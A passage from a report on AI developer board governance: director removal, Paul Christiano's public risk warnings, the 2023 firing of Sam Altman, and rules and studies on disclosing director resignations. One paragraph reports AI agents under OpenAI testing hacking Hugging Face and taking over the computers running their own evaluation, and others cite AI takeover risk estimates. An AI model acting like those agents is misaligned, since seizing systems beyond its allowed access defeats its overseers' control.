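| A director of the OpenAI Foundation | Whoever its bylaws name, possibly her fellow directors |

At Anthropic, the stockholders may be able to remove a director elected by the Trust even if the Trust wants to keep her. Under Delaware's default rule, only the class of stock that elected a director can remove her without cause, but the stockholders as a whole can remove her for cause, after telling her the charges and letting her answer them. Leaking confidential test results might well count as cause. The founders' 50.1% could then be enough to remove her, though the Trust should still have a say in replacing her.

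The Court of Chancery can also remove a director, at the request of the company or of a stockholder suing on its behalf. The director must already have been convicted of an offense connected with her duties or been found by a court to have breached her duty of loyalty. The Court of Chancery must also find that she acted in bad faith and that removing her is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. Michael would probably have kept his seat under this test even before the court vacated its ruling, because Noble did not think he had acted mainly in bad faith.

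Employees have far less protection than directors. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, whom it suspected of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The company said it dismissed them for violating its policies on sensitive information, not for speaking out, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three disputed this in a letter, writing that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Even if a director had encouraged them, a director acting alone normally cannot authorize a disclosure for the company.

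### Paul Christiano's public warnings

Christiano has tested how much a serving director can say without revealing secrets. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he meant his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. In a footnote, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. The statement includes no terms governing what he may say as a director.

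He also posted the statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Commenters understood that he had softened his tone because he was now a director, and one thought such compromises were typical for someone joining a company's board.

In the same discussion, Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, appears to have confirmed that he had earlier signed its standard exit agreement. The clause reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* barred departing employees from making disparaging statements to outsiders "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". In 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from this promise unless it was mutual, so the clause probably no longer limits Christiano.

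Christiano became blunter in November, when he warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. He put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly as they could, and said they might need to slow down or stop. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) includes the lectures and an introduction in which the host, Rob Wiblin, explains that Christiano was speaking as an individual and not for OpenAI or its board.

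A disclaimer like this is the natural way to respect a one-voice policy, but it has little effect on headlines. BetaKit's report on the lectures, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), gave his board seat in its title. The September statement had fared worse. Christiano wrote about the whole industry and disclaimed any particular criticism of OpenAI, but Raj's report was headlined *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

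Paul Christiano's warnings are opinions supported by public evidence. In one of his main examples, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. The incident involved OpenAI, but it was already in the news. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* noted that he did not discuss the decisions of specific companies when he spoke to journalists in October.

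A director's opinion can look like a hint about what he has heard in private. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as putting the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. That may not be a real change from his 4% in September. But he also said that recent events had greatly shifted his view of how fast AI could advance, and he named two that were public, AI's results in mathematics and computer science and an outside evaluator's report on Anthropic. Listeners still cannot tell whether anything he learned at OpenAI also influenced him, and he could not easily tell them without disclosing what he had learned.

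OpenAI would struggle to call any of this disloyal under Noble's reasoning. Christiano does not seem to have revealed confidential information or tried to deprive the company of money. As a Foundation director, he owes loyalty to a nonprofit whose mission is to make AI benefit humanity, and the OpenAI Foundation welcomed him as someone "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". His position is weaker if the Foundation's bylaws let its directors remove one another, because he could then lose his seat without breaking any rule.

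Some of Christiano's critics think the main drawback of his joining the board is self-censorship. A former OpenAI researcher argued in the LessWrong discussion that by joining, Christiano had in effect committed himself not to speak honestly about AI companies. Another reader thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice for influence inside powerful institutions while others stayed independent. The November lectures are good evidence that Christiano still speaks publicly about the danger, but much weaker evidence that he would publicly oppose a particular OpenAI release, because explaining his reasons might require him to reveal test results and what other directors said.

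## The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 as a test of board rules

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, published a paper, and some of her colleagues thought she should lose her seat over it. The following month she and three other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within five days. The best evidence about what happened comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several of the people involved testified under oath, and a jury in Oakland heard much of their testimony in May 2026.

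### The paper and the attempt to remove its author

Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and wrote the paper, *Decoding Intentions*, with two other researchers. It examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise about AI. CSET's summary defines "costly signals" as statements or actions that would damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if the sender backed down. In one of three case studies, on the release of language models, *Decoding Intentions* credits Anthropic with sending such a signal by holding back Claude until a rival had released something similar. According to the paper, this showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

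In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Altman had told colleagues by email that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He thought any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, which is the usual argument for a one-voice policy and a fair point about how readers react. But Toner was writing as an academic about events that had been in the news, and nobody seems to have accused her of revealing a secret. She had done nothing wrong under the legal tests for disloyalty.

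Toner's colleagues could still try to remove her. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified in October 2025 that he found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He said he had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it, according to the testimony posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, also testified that he had supported removing Toner but gave no reason, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*.

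The board had six members. With Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all in favor of removing Toner, one more vote would have made a majority, so Tasha McCauley's view mattered a good deal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported from the trial that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner. The Verge's live blog of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), identified that director as Sutskever and added that McCauley denied ever suggesting Toner's removal. Altman rejects the accusation, and The Mendocino Voice reported that under cross-examination he disagreed with all four witnesses who had accused him of misleading them.

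The argument over what a director may publish had turned into one over whether Altman, the chief executive, was manipulating the board. By then Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Several directors had recently left, and Sutskever testified that he had waited until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

### How four directors removed two

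Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it only to the three directors who did not work at OpenAI: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. They had asked him for supporting screenshots, and most of those he used came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions.

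On November 16, 2023, all four signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board, though Brockman could stay on as an employee.

| Director | On removing Toner | On firing Altman | Afterwards |
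| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | In favor, by Toner's account | Left out | Chief executive again within five days, director again in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | In favor | Left out | Returned as president |
| Ilya Sutskever | In favor at one point | Signed, then asked for Altman's return | Lost his seat |
| Adam D'Angelo | Not known | Signed | Kept his seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Denied suggesting it | Signed | Resigned |
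| Helen Toner | – | Signed | Resigned |

It is unclear whether the four directors signed a formal written consent or signed to record a vote at a meeting. The difference matters because written consent must be unanimous by default, and two of the six directors did not sign. A meeting needed a quorum of four, so the four could have acted there only if all of them attended. But Brockman would have been entitled to notice of the meeting, and Fortune (2024) reported that he did not know what the others were doing. By comparison, Jason Kalisman, the hotel company director whose colleagues planned a deal without his knowledge, got a day's notice. The nonprofit's charter and bylaws could, however, have allowed a looser procedure.

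No court ruled on the point. Altman and Brockman negotiated their return instead of suing, and the board reversed its decision before anyone might have wanted a ruling.

The directors had also done little to check their evidence. Toner testified that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or sought input from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever's memo listed people the board might talk to, but he had not interviewed them himself and recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. One of his examples concerned the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. He admitted in his deposition that he had known about it only secondhand and still did not know whether the review had taken place. He said the board's process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

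### Why the board said so little

The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Altman testified that the directors also refused to explain further in private (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they told him it was too late to stop it. On the Sunday, the board issued a second statement, in which it stood by the decision and said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its supervision of the company. It again gave no examples.

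Toner said in a 2024 interview, which Lawler (2024) covered for The Verge, that the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. They therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers before the vote.

None of the directors has fully explained their silence after the dismissal. Part of the reason was probably that much of the evidence came from Murati, and publishing it would have exposed her as a source just as she was taking over the company. Murati could have spoken up herself, but Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Murati had told the board that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless it could legitimize the decision. In Toner's view, Murati did not see that her own support would have legitimized it.

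The directors have described very little of the legal advice they received. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that, once the crisis began, a company lawyer had argued that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. She called this an "intimidation tactic" (Fortune, 2023) and replied that the nonprofit's mission came first. Her legal point was good, because the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, for which keeping the business alive was only a means to an end. But it was a much worse argument to put to the staff. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He disagreed at the time.

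### How the decision came apart

Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Within days, more than 750 of them, over 90% of the staff according to Foley & Lardner (2024), had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire the entire company. The signatories, with Murati's name listed first, attacked the process the board had followed.

The employees had several reasons to sign. McCauley testified that the firing coincided with a tender offer, in which staff could sell their shares, so many stood to lose money if the company collapsed. She and other directors had also heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she thought AI safety would fare even worse if everyone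 moved to Microsoft, so her signature was not a sign of confidence in Altman.

Microsoft had strong reasons to step in, since it had invested $13 billion and had no say in the decision. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to make sure Altman and Brockman joined Microsoft instead of starting a competitor. Microsoft's job offer also removed most of the risk for employees who threatened to quit.

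The directors had no comparable offer to make. On the Saturday they discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge. Toner called this worth considering among difficult options, while Sutskever was very unhappy about it. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. By early Monday the board had replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Sutskever then signed the employees' letter, so three of the four directors who had removed Altman still publicly supported the decision. On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

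### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board asked two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee an investigation. They hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 the board declared its full confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat on the board.

OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that:

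- a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board had led to the firing
- the board's statement of November 17 accurately gave its decision and reasons
- the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances
- the board acted too fast to make a full inquiry, warn key stakeholders or let Altman respond
- the board had broad discretion to fire him, but his conduct did not require it to

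The summary of the investigation confirms that the directors gave their real reason for dismissing Altman, which undercuts the theory that they were hiding a dangerous discovery. It does not say whether the investigators thought Altman had misled the directors. The phrase "breakdown in trust" leaves that open, because a board can also lose trust in an honest chief executive.

The former directors complained that they could not rely on what they heard about safety, among other things. They did not testify that a particular model had frightened them into acting. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had said a new model did not need to go before the company's safety board. McCauley was concerned that a nonprofit board could not oversee the business below it without trustworthy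 information. WilmerHale could classify this as a problem of trust, but it was also a safety problem for directors whose job was to keep AI safe.

The trial of Musk's claims did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the judge let witnesses mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. To avoid a mini-trial on the investigation, she barred defense witnesses from testifying that a prominent firm had carried out an independent one. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) on The Verge's live blog. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but its verdict was only on Musk's claims about the charity.

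### Why the board lost

One explanation is that management had kept information from the directors. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis, then a director, also recalled that the board had been extremely concerned about not hearing of it in advance. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund. He testified that he held it temporarily for tax reasons and never made money from it. Despite Altman's denials, there is good evidence that the board was poorly informed, since several people who worked with him described the same problem under oath. That explains why the directors acted and why they thought they had to do so secretly, but not why they had no plan for the following week.

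Poor preparation better explains the board's defeat, and the strongest evidence for this is the directors' own testimony. They had not secured Murati's public support or spoken to Microsoft, and they apparently had not thought about what the tender offer meant to employees. Murati, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, testified that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent.

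The behavior of Murati and Sutskever suggests that the board might have lost even if it had explained its decision publicly. Murati texted Altman early on the Monday that the directors had told her all their reasons, and she still wanted him back. Sutskever had written the memo. Both knew far more than any public statement would have revealed, and both signed the letter. By then they were facing the possible collapse of the company, which a list of Altman's alleged lies did nothing to prevent.

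A third view is that the staff and Microsoft would have beaten the board whatever it did. Musk made a version of this argument in his complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced, alleging that Microsoft and Altman used their positions to force a majority of the directors out. Microsoft and the staff had enough power to win, but the board made it much easier for them by surprising everyone at once, and nobody knows what would have happened if Murati had defended the decision on the first day. The evidence best supports a mixed explanation, in which bad information led the directors to act and poor preparation left them without allies against people who could take the company apart. Better publicity alone would probably not have saved the directors.

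### Whether different rules would have helped

Rules on dissent would have done little, because they protect directors who lose a vote, and these directors had won. Collective responsibility might have kept Sutskever from signing the letter, but it would also have bound him to a decision he had come to think was destroying OpenAI, and it would not have stopped any employees from leaving.

With proper notice, Altman and Brockman would have attended the meeting and lost the vote 4–2 if the other four directors had held firm. The four feared that they would not, and Sutskever's change of mind three days later suggests that they had reason to worry.

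An open inquiry before the vote had more promise. The other four directors had the votes to set up a committee without Altman and Brockman and give it its own lawyers, which is roughly what the new board did afterwards. Altman would have known about the inquiry and could have fought it. But the committee could have interviewed the people named in the memo and given Altman a hearing. Murati would also have had to decide whether to stand by her account before the company was in danger. If the findings had been bad enough, Microsoft and the staff would have had to respond to them instead of attacking the process. OpenAI's reforms in March 2024 included new governance guidelines and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which might bring complaints like Murati's to a board sooner.

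The directors could also have taken their concerns to the attorney general of Delaware or California. An official investigation would have been harder to dismiss as a coup, and it could have obtained documents that the board did not have. But it would have taken months, and an attorney general had no power to stop employees from accepting jobs at Microsoft. McCauley testified that the failure of OpenAI's internal governance was a reason for stronger government regulation of advanced AI, so that decisions affecting the public would not all depend on one chief executive.

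## Resigning in disagreement and disclosing the reason

A director who loses a vote on a dangerous model can resign over it. Under Delaware law, she only has to notify the company and does not need the board's acceptance. Making her reason public is harder, because her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves. A company listed in the United States must report every director's departure, and sometimes the disagreement that led to it. OpenAI is a private company, so securities law did not require it to explain why two of the directors who had fired Sam Altman gave up their seats in 2023.

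### What a US-listed company must report

Listed American companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a public form called Form 8-K. Item 5.02(a) of the form applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement with the company. It also applies when stockholders remove a director for cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007) explains most of the procedure for a resignation:

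1. The director tells the company that she has decided to resign. As *Director Resignations* (2025) notes, the duty to report begins with this notice, even if she plans to stay for another month.
2. The company works out whether a disagreement caused her decision. The disagreement must relate to the company's "operations, policies, or practices", and at least one executive officer must know about it.
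3. The company files the form within four business days of her notice. It briefly describes the disagreement that it believes caused her resignation, in whole or in part, and attaches anything she wrote to the company about the circumstances.
4. The company gives her a copy of its account no later than the day it files.
5. She can answer with a letter saying whether she agrees. The company must file that letter within two business days of receiving it.

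Without such a disagreement, the company files under Item 5.02(b) and reports only that she is leaving and when.

Item 5.02 binds the company, and a resigning director has no duty under it to give a reason. The SEC enforces the rule and does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A late report can also make it harder for the company to raise money. In one recent exchange, SEC staff questioned whether Klotho Neurosciences could still use a short registration form after it apparently reported a director's resignation late.

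A dispute over whether to release a model would almost certainly concern a company's operations or policies. At Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei are both executives and directors, so an executive officer would normally hear any objection raised at a board meeting. An executive officer might not learn of an objection that a director shared only with other outside directors.

The rule has applied to Anthropic since it listed in November 2026. It also applies to the other listed companies, which are Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX. It did not apply to Jay Kreps, who left Anthropic's board six months before the listing. Nor does it apply to Anthropic's trustees, because they are not directors of the company.

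OpenAI is still private, so neither of its boards has to explain a resignation to investors. A stock market listing for OpenAI Group would change that only for OpenAI Group's directors. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, could still resign over a model's safety without anyone having to report why.

### Tom Perkins leaves Hewlett-Packard

In January 2006 Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer maker, began investigating who was leaking its board's discussions to the press. Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist who chaired the board's nominating and governance committee, believed he had an understanding with Patricia Dunn, the board's chair. Under it, they would speak privately to the leaker, get a promise to stop, and tell the other directors that the matter was closed without naming anyone.

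By April the investigators had tentatively identified a long-serving director as the source of the leak. Dunn consulted the chief executive, the company's lawyers and the head of the audit committee, then took the findings to the full board. At the meeting on May 18, the director explained himself and left the room, and the others argued for about 90 minutes. Perkins objected repeatedly to naming the director in front of everyone, and thought that asking him to resign was too harsh for a fairly minor offense. The board voted by secret ballot to ask for his resignation. Perkins immediately resigned and walked out. The director who had leaked refused to resign.

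HP reported Perkins's departure four days later under Item 5.02(b) and gave no reason. Its lawyers had concluded that he had fallen out with Dunn personally, not with the company. Because HP treated the resignation as ordinary, it also failed to send him a copy of its filing, a step meant to give him a chance to reply. It disclosed more only on September 6, after Perkins and SEC staff started asking questions.

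By then the investigation was becoming a scandal because HP's investigators had obtained directors' and journalists' phone records by impersonating them. Dunn lost her position, and the criminal charges against her were later dropped, according to *HP Settles Charges Over Board Shakeup* (2007).

In May 2007 the SEC rejected HP's distinction between a disagreement with its chair and a disagreement with the company. Perkins had objected to the decision to bring the findings to the full board and to the vote to request a resignation. The SEC found that both objections concerned how HP governed itself and handled sensitive information, so HP should have disclosed them. It ordered HP not to break the rule again but imposed no fine, and HP admitted no wrongdoing (Parloff, 2007, *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe*).

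In 2008, SEC staff adopted the same reading in general guidance, which PwC's *Section 217. Item 5.02* reproduces. The guidance would help a director who resigns because the majority skipped a safety review or moved a decision to a committee without her. Her company could not avoid disclosing her disagreement on the ground that she objected only to the process, not the model.

### How the reason stays hidden

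HP's minutes recorded Perkins's objections, but most departures leave much less evidence. If a director says she wants more time for other work, the company can report an ordinary resignation unless its executives know she is leaving over a disagreement, in which case the rule still applies. But the company has to describe only the disagreement it *believes* caused her to leave, and when both sides want a quiet exit, nobody has much reason to challenge that belief.

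A company can also drop a dissenting director without filing anything at the time. SEC staff guidance in PwC's *Section 117. Item 5.02* confirms that a decision not to renominate a director does not require a Form 8-K. The company must file one if the director resigns on hearing the news or tells the company that she refuses to stand again. At Anthropic, a director who depends on the general stockholder vote could therefore lose her seat over a safety dispute with no report of the dispute, if she served out her term.

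Peter Thiel's exit from Meta shows how little a filing can reveal about why a director left. In February 2022 Meta announced that he would not stand for re-election and mentioned no disagreement. According to Eckstein and Granov's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, later press reports described him challenging Mark Zuckerberg over Meta's heavy spending on virtual worlds. Other reports at the time said he was leaving to support political candidates. Both accounts could be true. Item 5.02(a) applies even when a disagreement is only part of the reason for leaving, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was part of Thiel's.

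Eckstein and Granov went through 54,404 Form 8-K filings by companies in the S&P 500 index from 2016 to 2024. They found 3,825 that reported resignations, of which four disclosed a disagreement:

- Six directors left the Williams Companies together in 2016 after failing to oust the chief executive.
- Four left Bio-Rad Laboratories in 2017 over executive appointments and governance.
- Dominique Mielle left PG&E in 2020, partly over how it was carrying out the California governor's demands for reform.
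- Steven Shulman left Walgreens in 2022 after the company declined to classify him as independent and excluded him from several meetings.

The resulting rate of 0.1% is probably too low for directors alone, because the 3,825 filings include senior executives, to whom Item 5.02(a) does not apply. An earlier study covering 2004 to 2012 found disclosed disagreements in about 1.6% of its sample. Some directors do leave because they are busy or ill, so neither figure measures how many disagreements companies concealed. Eckstein and Granov give plausible reasons for directors' silence. Directors worry about lawsuits and about a reputation as troublemakers, they like their colleagues, and they often hold stock that would fall if they protested.

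Directors who speak out when they resign tend to know where the problem is. Dewally and Peck studied outside directors who announced their own resignations. About half publicly criticized the company, and these critics were finance professionals who had served on the audit and compensation committees. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be a technical expert on a safety committee, who could judge a failed test herself and might have a career outside corporate boards to return to.

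A director who wants her reason published should put it in a letter to the company before she leaves. The letter makes it hard for executives to claim they didn't know her reason, and once Item 5.02(a) applies, the company has to file the letter. She should leave out test results that could help someone misuse the model, since the filing is public.

### Hong Kong and India ask for more

Hong Kong's stock exchange requires a listed company to announce the reasons a director gave for resigning, including any disagreement, and to state whether there is anything shareholders need to know. The rule applies to several Chinese AI developers, including Tencent, SenseTime, and two companies that listed in January 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax.

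The main difference from the American rule is that a Hong Kong company has to give a reason for every resignation and say whether the director disagreed with the board, while an American one can simply report that a director has left. Hong Kong notices commonly cite other commitments, then give a standard assurance that the director has no disagreement with the board and that nothing needs stockholders' attention. A director who lets that assurance stand when it is untrue is helping to mislead investors, which is more serious than saying nothing.

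When an independent director of a listed company in India resigns, the company must send the stock exchanges her resignation letter and detailed reasons within seven days. She must also confirm that she had no other material reasons.

| | United States | Hong Kong | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which resignations need a reason | Those caused by a disagreement | All directors' | All independent directors' |
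| Who vouches for it | The company | The company, reporting what the director said | The director |
| Deadline | Four business days | As soon as practicable | Seven days |
| Who enforces it | SEC | The stock exchange | The securities regulator and the exchanges |

Neither Asian rule applies to Anthropic or OpenAI, but an AI developer could easily add an Indian-style confirmation to its own governance guidelines. The confirmation would not guarantee honesty, but a director who wanted to leave quietly over a safety problem would have to sign a false statement to do so.

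### When resigning can itself be a breach

Directors sometimes assume that they can escape responsibility for a problem by leaving. Two Delaware judges cast doubt on that in 2013.

Puda Coal was a Delaware company whose business was in China. Stockholders alleged that its chief executive, who also chaired the board, had transferred the company's assets to himself, and that the independent directors didn't notice for 18 months, until an outsider told them. The independent directors, who held a majority on the board, tried to investigate, met with obstruction and resigned, which left the man they suspected in control of the company.

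Chancellor Leo Strine refused to dismiss the stockholders' claims against the directors who had resigned. Katz and McIntosh (2013), in *Can You Resign from the Board of a Troubled Company?*, quote his warning that "there are some circumstances in which running away does not immunize you". Strine was not sure that the directors had met their duties if they believed that the chief executive had stolen the company's assets but quit without making the company act, for example by joining the stockholders' lawsuit.

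A second judge, Sam Glasscock, reached a similar view two months later in a case about Fuqi, a jewelry company from which $130 million had gone to third parties in China. Two of its directors said they had resigned in protest. Glasscock thought they could conceivably still be liable, though he stressed he had not yet seen any evidence.

Both rulings came early in the litigation, when a judge must assume that the stockholders' allegations are true. Neither judge found that a director had breached a duty by resigning. To win at trial, the stockholders would have had to prove a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, which is very hard to do. Clifford Chance's *A Failure to Monitor* (2013) nonetheless concluded that directors who resign after discovering serious problems may increase their risk of liability.

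A dispute about an AI release would usually be very different from Puda Coal, because releasing a model that some directors consider too risky may be legal. Katz and McIntosh think a director who disagrees with the board over strategy can normally leave on good terms. Under their advice for suspected wrongdoing, a director who suspected executives of falsifying a safety evaluation should try to stop it, press the board to bring in independent lawyers, and get her concerns into the minutes before resigning. In some cases she may have to serve out her term.

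How much a director could achieve by staying also matters. Puda's independent directors gave up the power to outvote the chief executive when they resigned, while a lone dissenter gives up one vote and her access to information. At Anthropic, the three directors whom the Trust elects alone might be tempted to resign together over a hidden danger to make the strongest possible protest. That would leave the remaining directors in charge until the Trust filled the seats, which is close to what Strine criticized. Telling the trustees first, and staying until they had replacements ready, would be safer for the directors and probably for everyone else.

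### What tends to follow a surprise departure

Even if directors rarely give their true reasons for leaving, outsiders can still ask whether unexpected departures are a warning sign. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, examined 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010. Most were routine, often because the director had reached retirement age. To find the others, they modeled how long directors usually stay, given their age, their other jobs, their attendance and the company's performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying another year was above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises by this measure.

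Trouble was more common in the 12 months after a surprise:

| Event | How often it happened in the whole sample | Increase after a surprise departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Stockholders sue for securities fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Share price falls extremely sharply in one month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1–3.3 points |

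The companies' shares also lagged by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month over the following year, after adjustment for the usual differences between stocks. This did not happen after expected departures.

The directors may have resigned because they saw trouble coming, or their absence may have caused it. To separate the two explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues used 124 deaths of directors, since deaths also remove directors but are not prompted by expected trouble at the company. Bad events did not become more common after the deaths, which suggests that the directors who resigned had seen trouble coming. With so few deaths, though, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of losing a good director.

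The basic mechanism should also apply to AI developers, because their directors too learn of problems before the public does. The figures apply less well, because all the events in the study hurt stockholders, and a company could release a dangerous model while its share price soared. A single resignation is also weak evidence, since on these figures nearly four in five surprise departures were not followed by a bad event within a year. If a director left Anthropic's board without explanation, the trustees would have good reason to call them, but the departure alone would be poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

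Outsiders may not learn much about a company from the reason a director gives for resigning. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues compared what outside directors said when they resigned with what happened to the companies afterwards. If directors were candid, those who cited harmless reasons should have left healthier companies. In a working-paper version, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, the stated reason had no relation to later performance, and more lawsuits followed whichever type of reason the director gave. The published version, *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (2018), adds that investors reacted badly to resignations but less than they should have, probably because the excuses reassured them.

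These are averages, so they cannot show that any particular director lied. But the incentive to be vague should be at least as strong in AI, because the industry is small and a director with technical expertise may want to work with the same companies again. Some AI directors joined their boards mainly because of the technology's risks, which gives them a reason to be candid, but none of these studies included enough of these directors to test whether they behave differently.

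### Directors whose dissenting votes are public

A director whose vote is public can also warn outsiders without resigning. Some central banks publish individual votes, but companies outside China almost never do. Since 2004, China's securities regulator has required companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, along with her name and opinion.

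Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every such case up to 2012 and found 859 disputed proposals at 609 board meetings. Dissent occurred at about 0.6% of meetings, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed. The dissenters had far more effect outside the boardroom. The company's share price fell by 2.0–2.6% on average around the announcement, and by 3.0–3.5% where few professional investors held the stock. Banks lent the company less afterwards, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation.

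Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain who dissented. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and chief executives of other companies were the least likely. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders dissented less, as did directors in their first three-year term, who still needed management's goodwill to get a second.

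Their caution made sense, because 44.6% of dissenters kept their seats for another term, compared with 55.6% of directors who had not dissented. But Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained more seats at other companies and were less likely to be punished when the regulator acted against the firm. In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du and colleagues (2018) found instead that vigilant directors in their Chinese data tended to lose directorships and gained no lasting reward, perhaps because companies prefer directors who will not make trouble. The evidence that dissent puts a director's current seat at risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that it later helps her career.

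Much about the Chinese setting is different. A dominant stockholder, often the state, controls many of the companies, and most of the disputes concerned deals and accounting, which investors can price more easily than a model's potential for misuse. Directors also knew their votes would become public, so the study cannot show how many would have objected in private.

The finding about reappointment is the most useful for Anthropic. Chinese directors held back from dissenting when they needed management's support to keep their seats, and the three Anthropic directors whom the Trust alone elects do not need that support. If Anthropic published its directors' votes on model releases, the seventh director, who also needs the nominating committee's consent, would risk more than those three by voting against a release.

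## Safety committees and their links to outside overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic

A director who has lost a vote on safety can also take her concern to a more powerful body. At OpenAI, she could go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop the company from releasing a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation and can rely on written commitments OpenAI made in October 2025. At Anthropic, she could turn to a committee of her own board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

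### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

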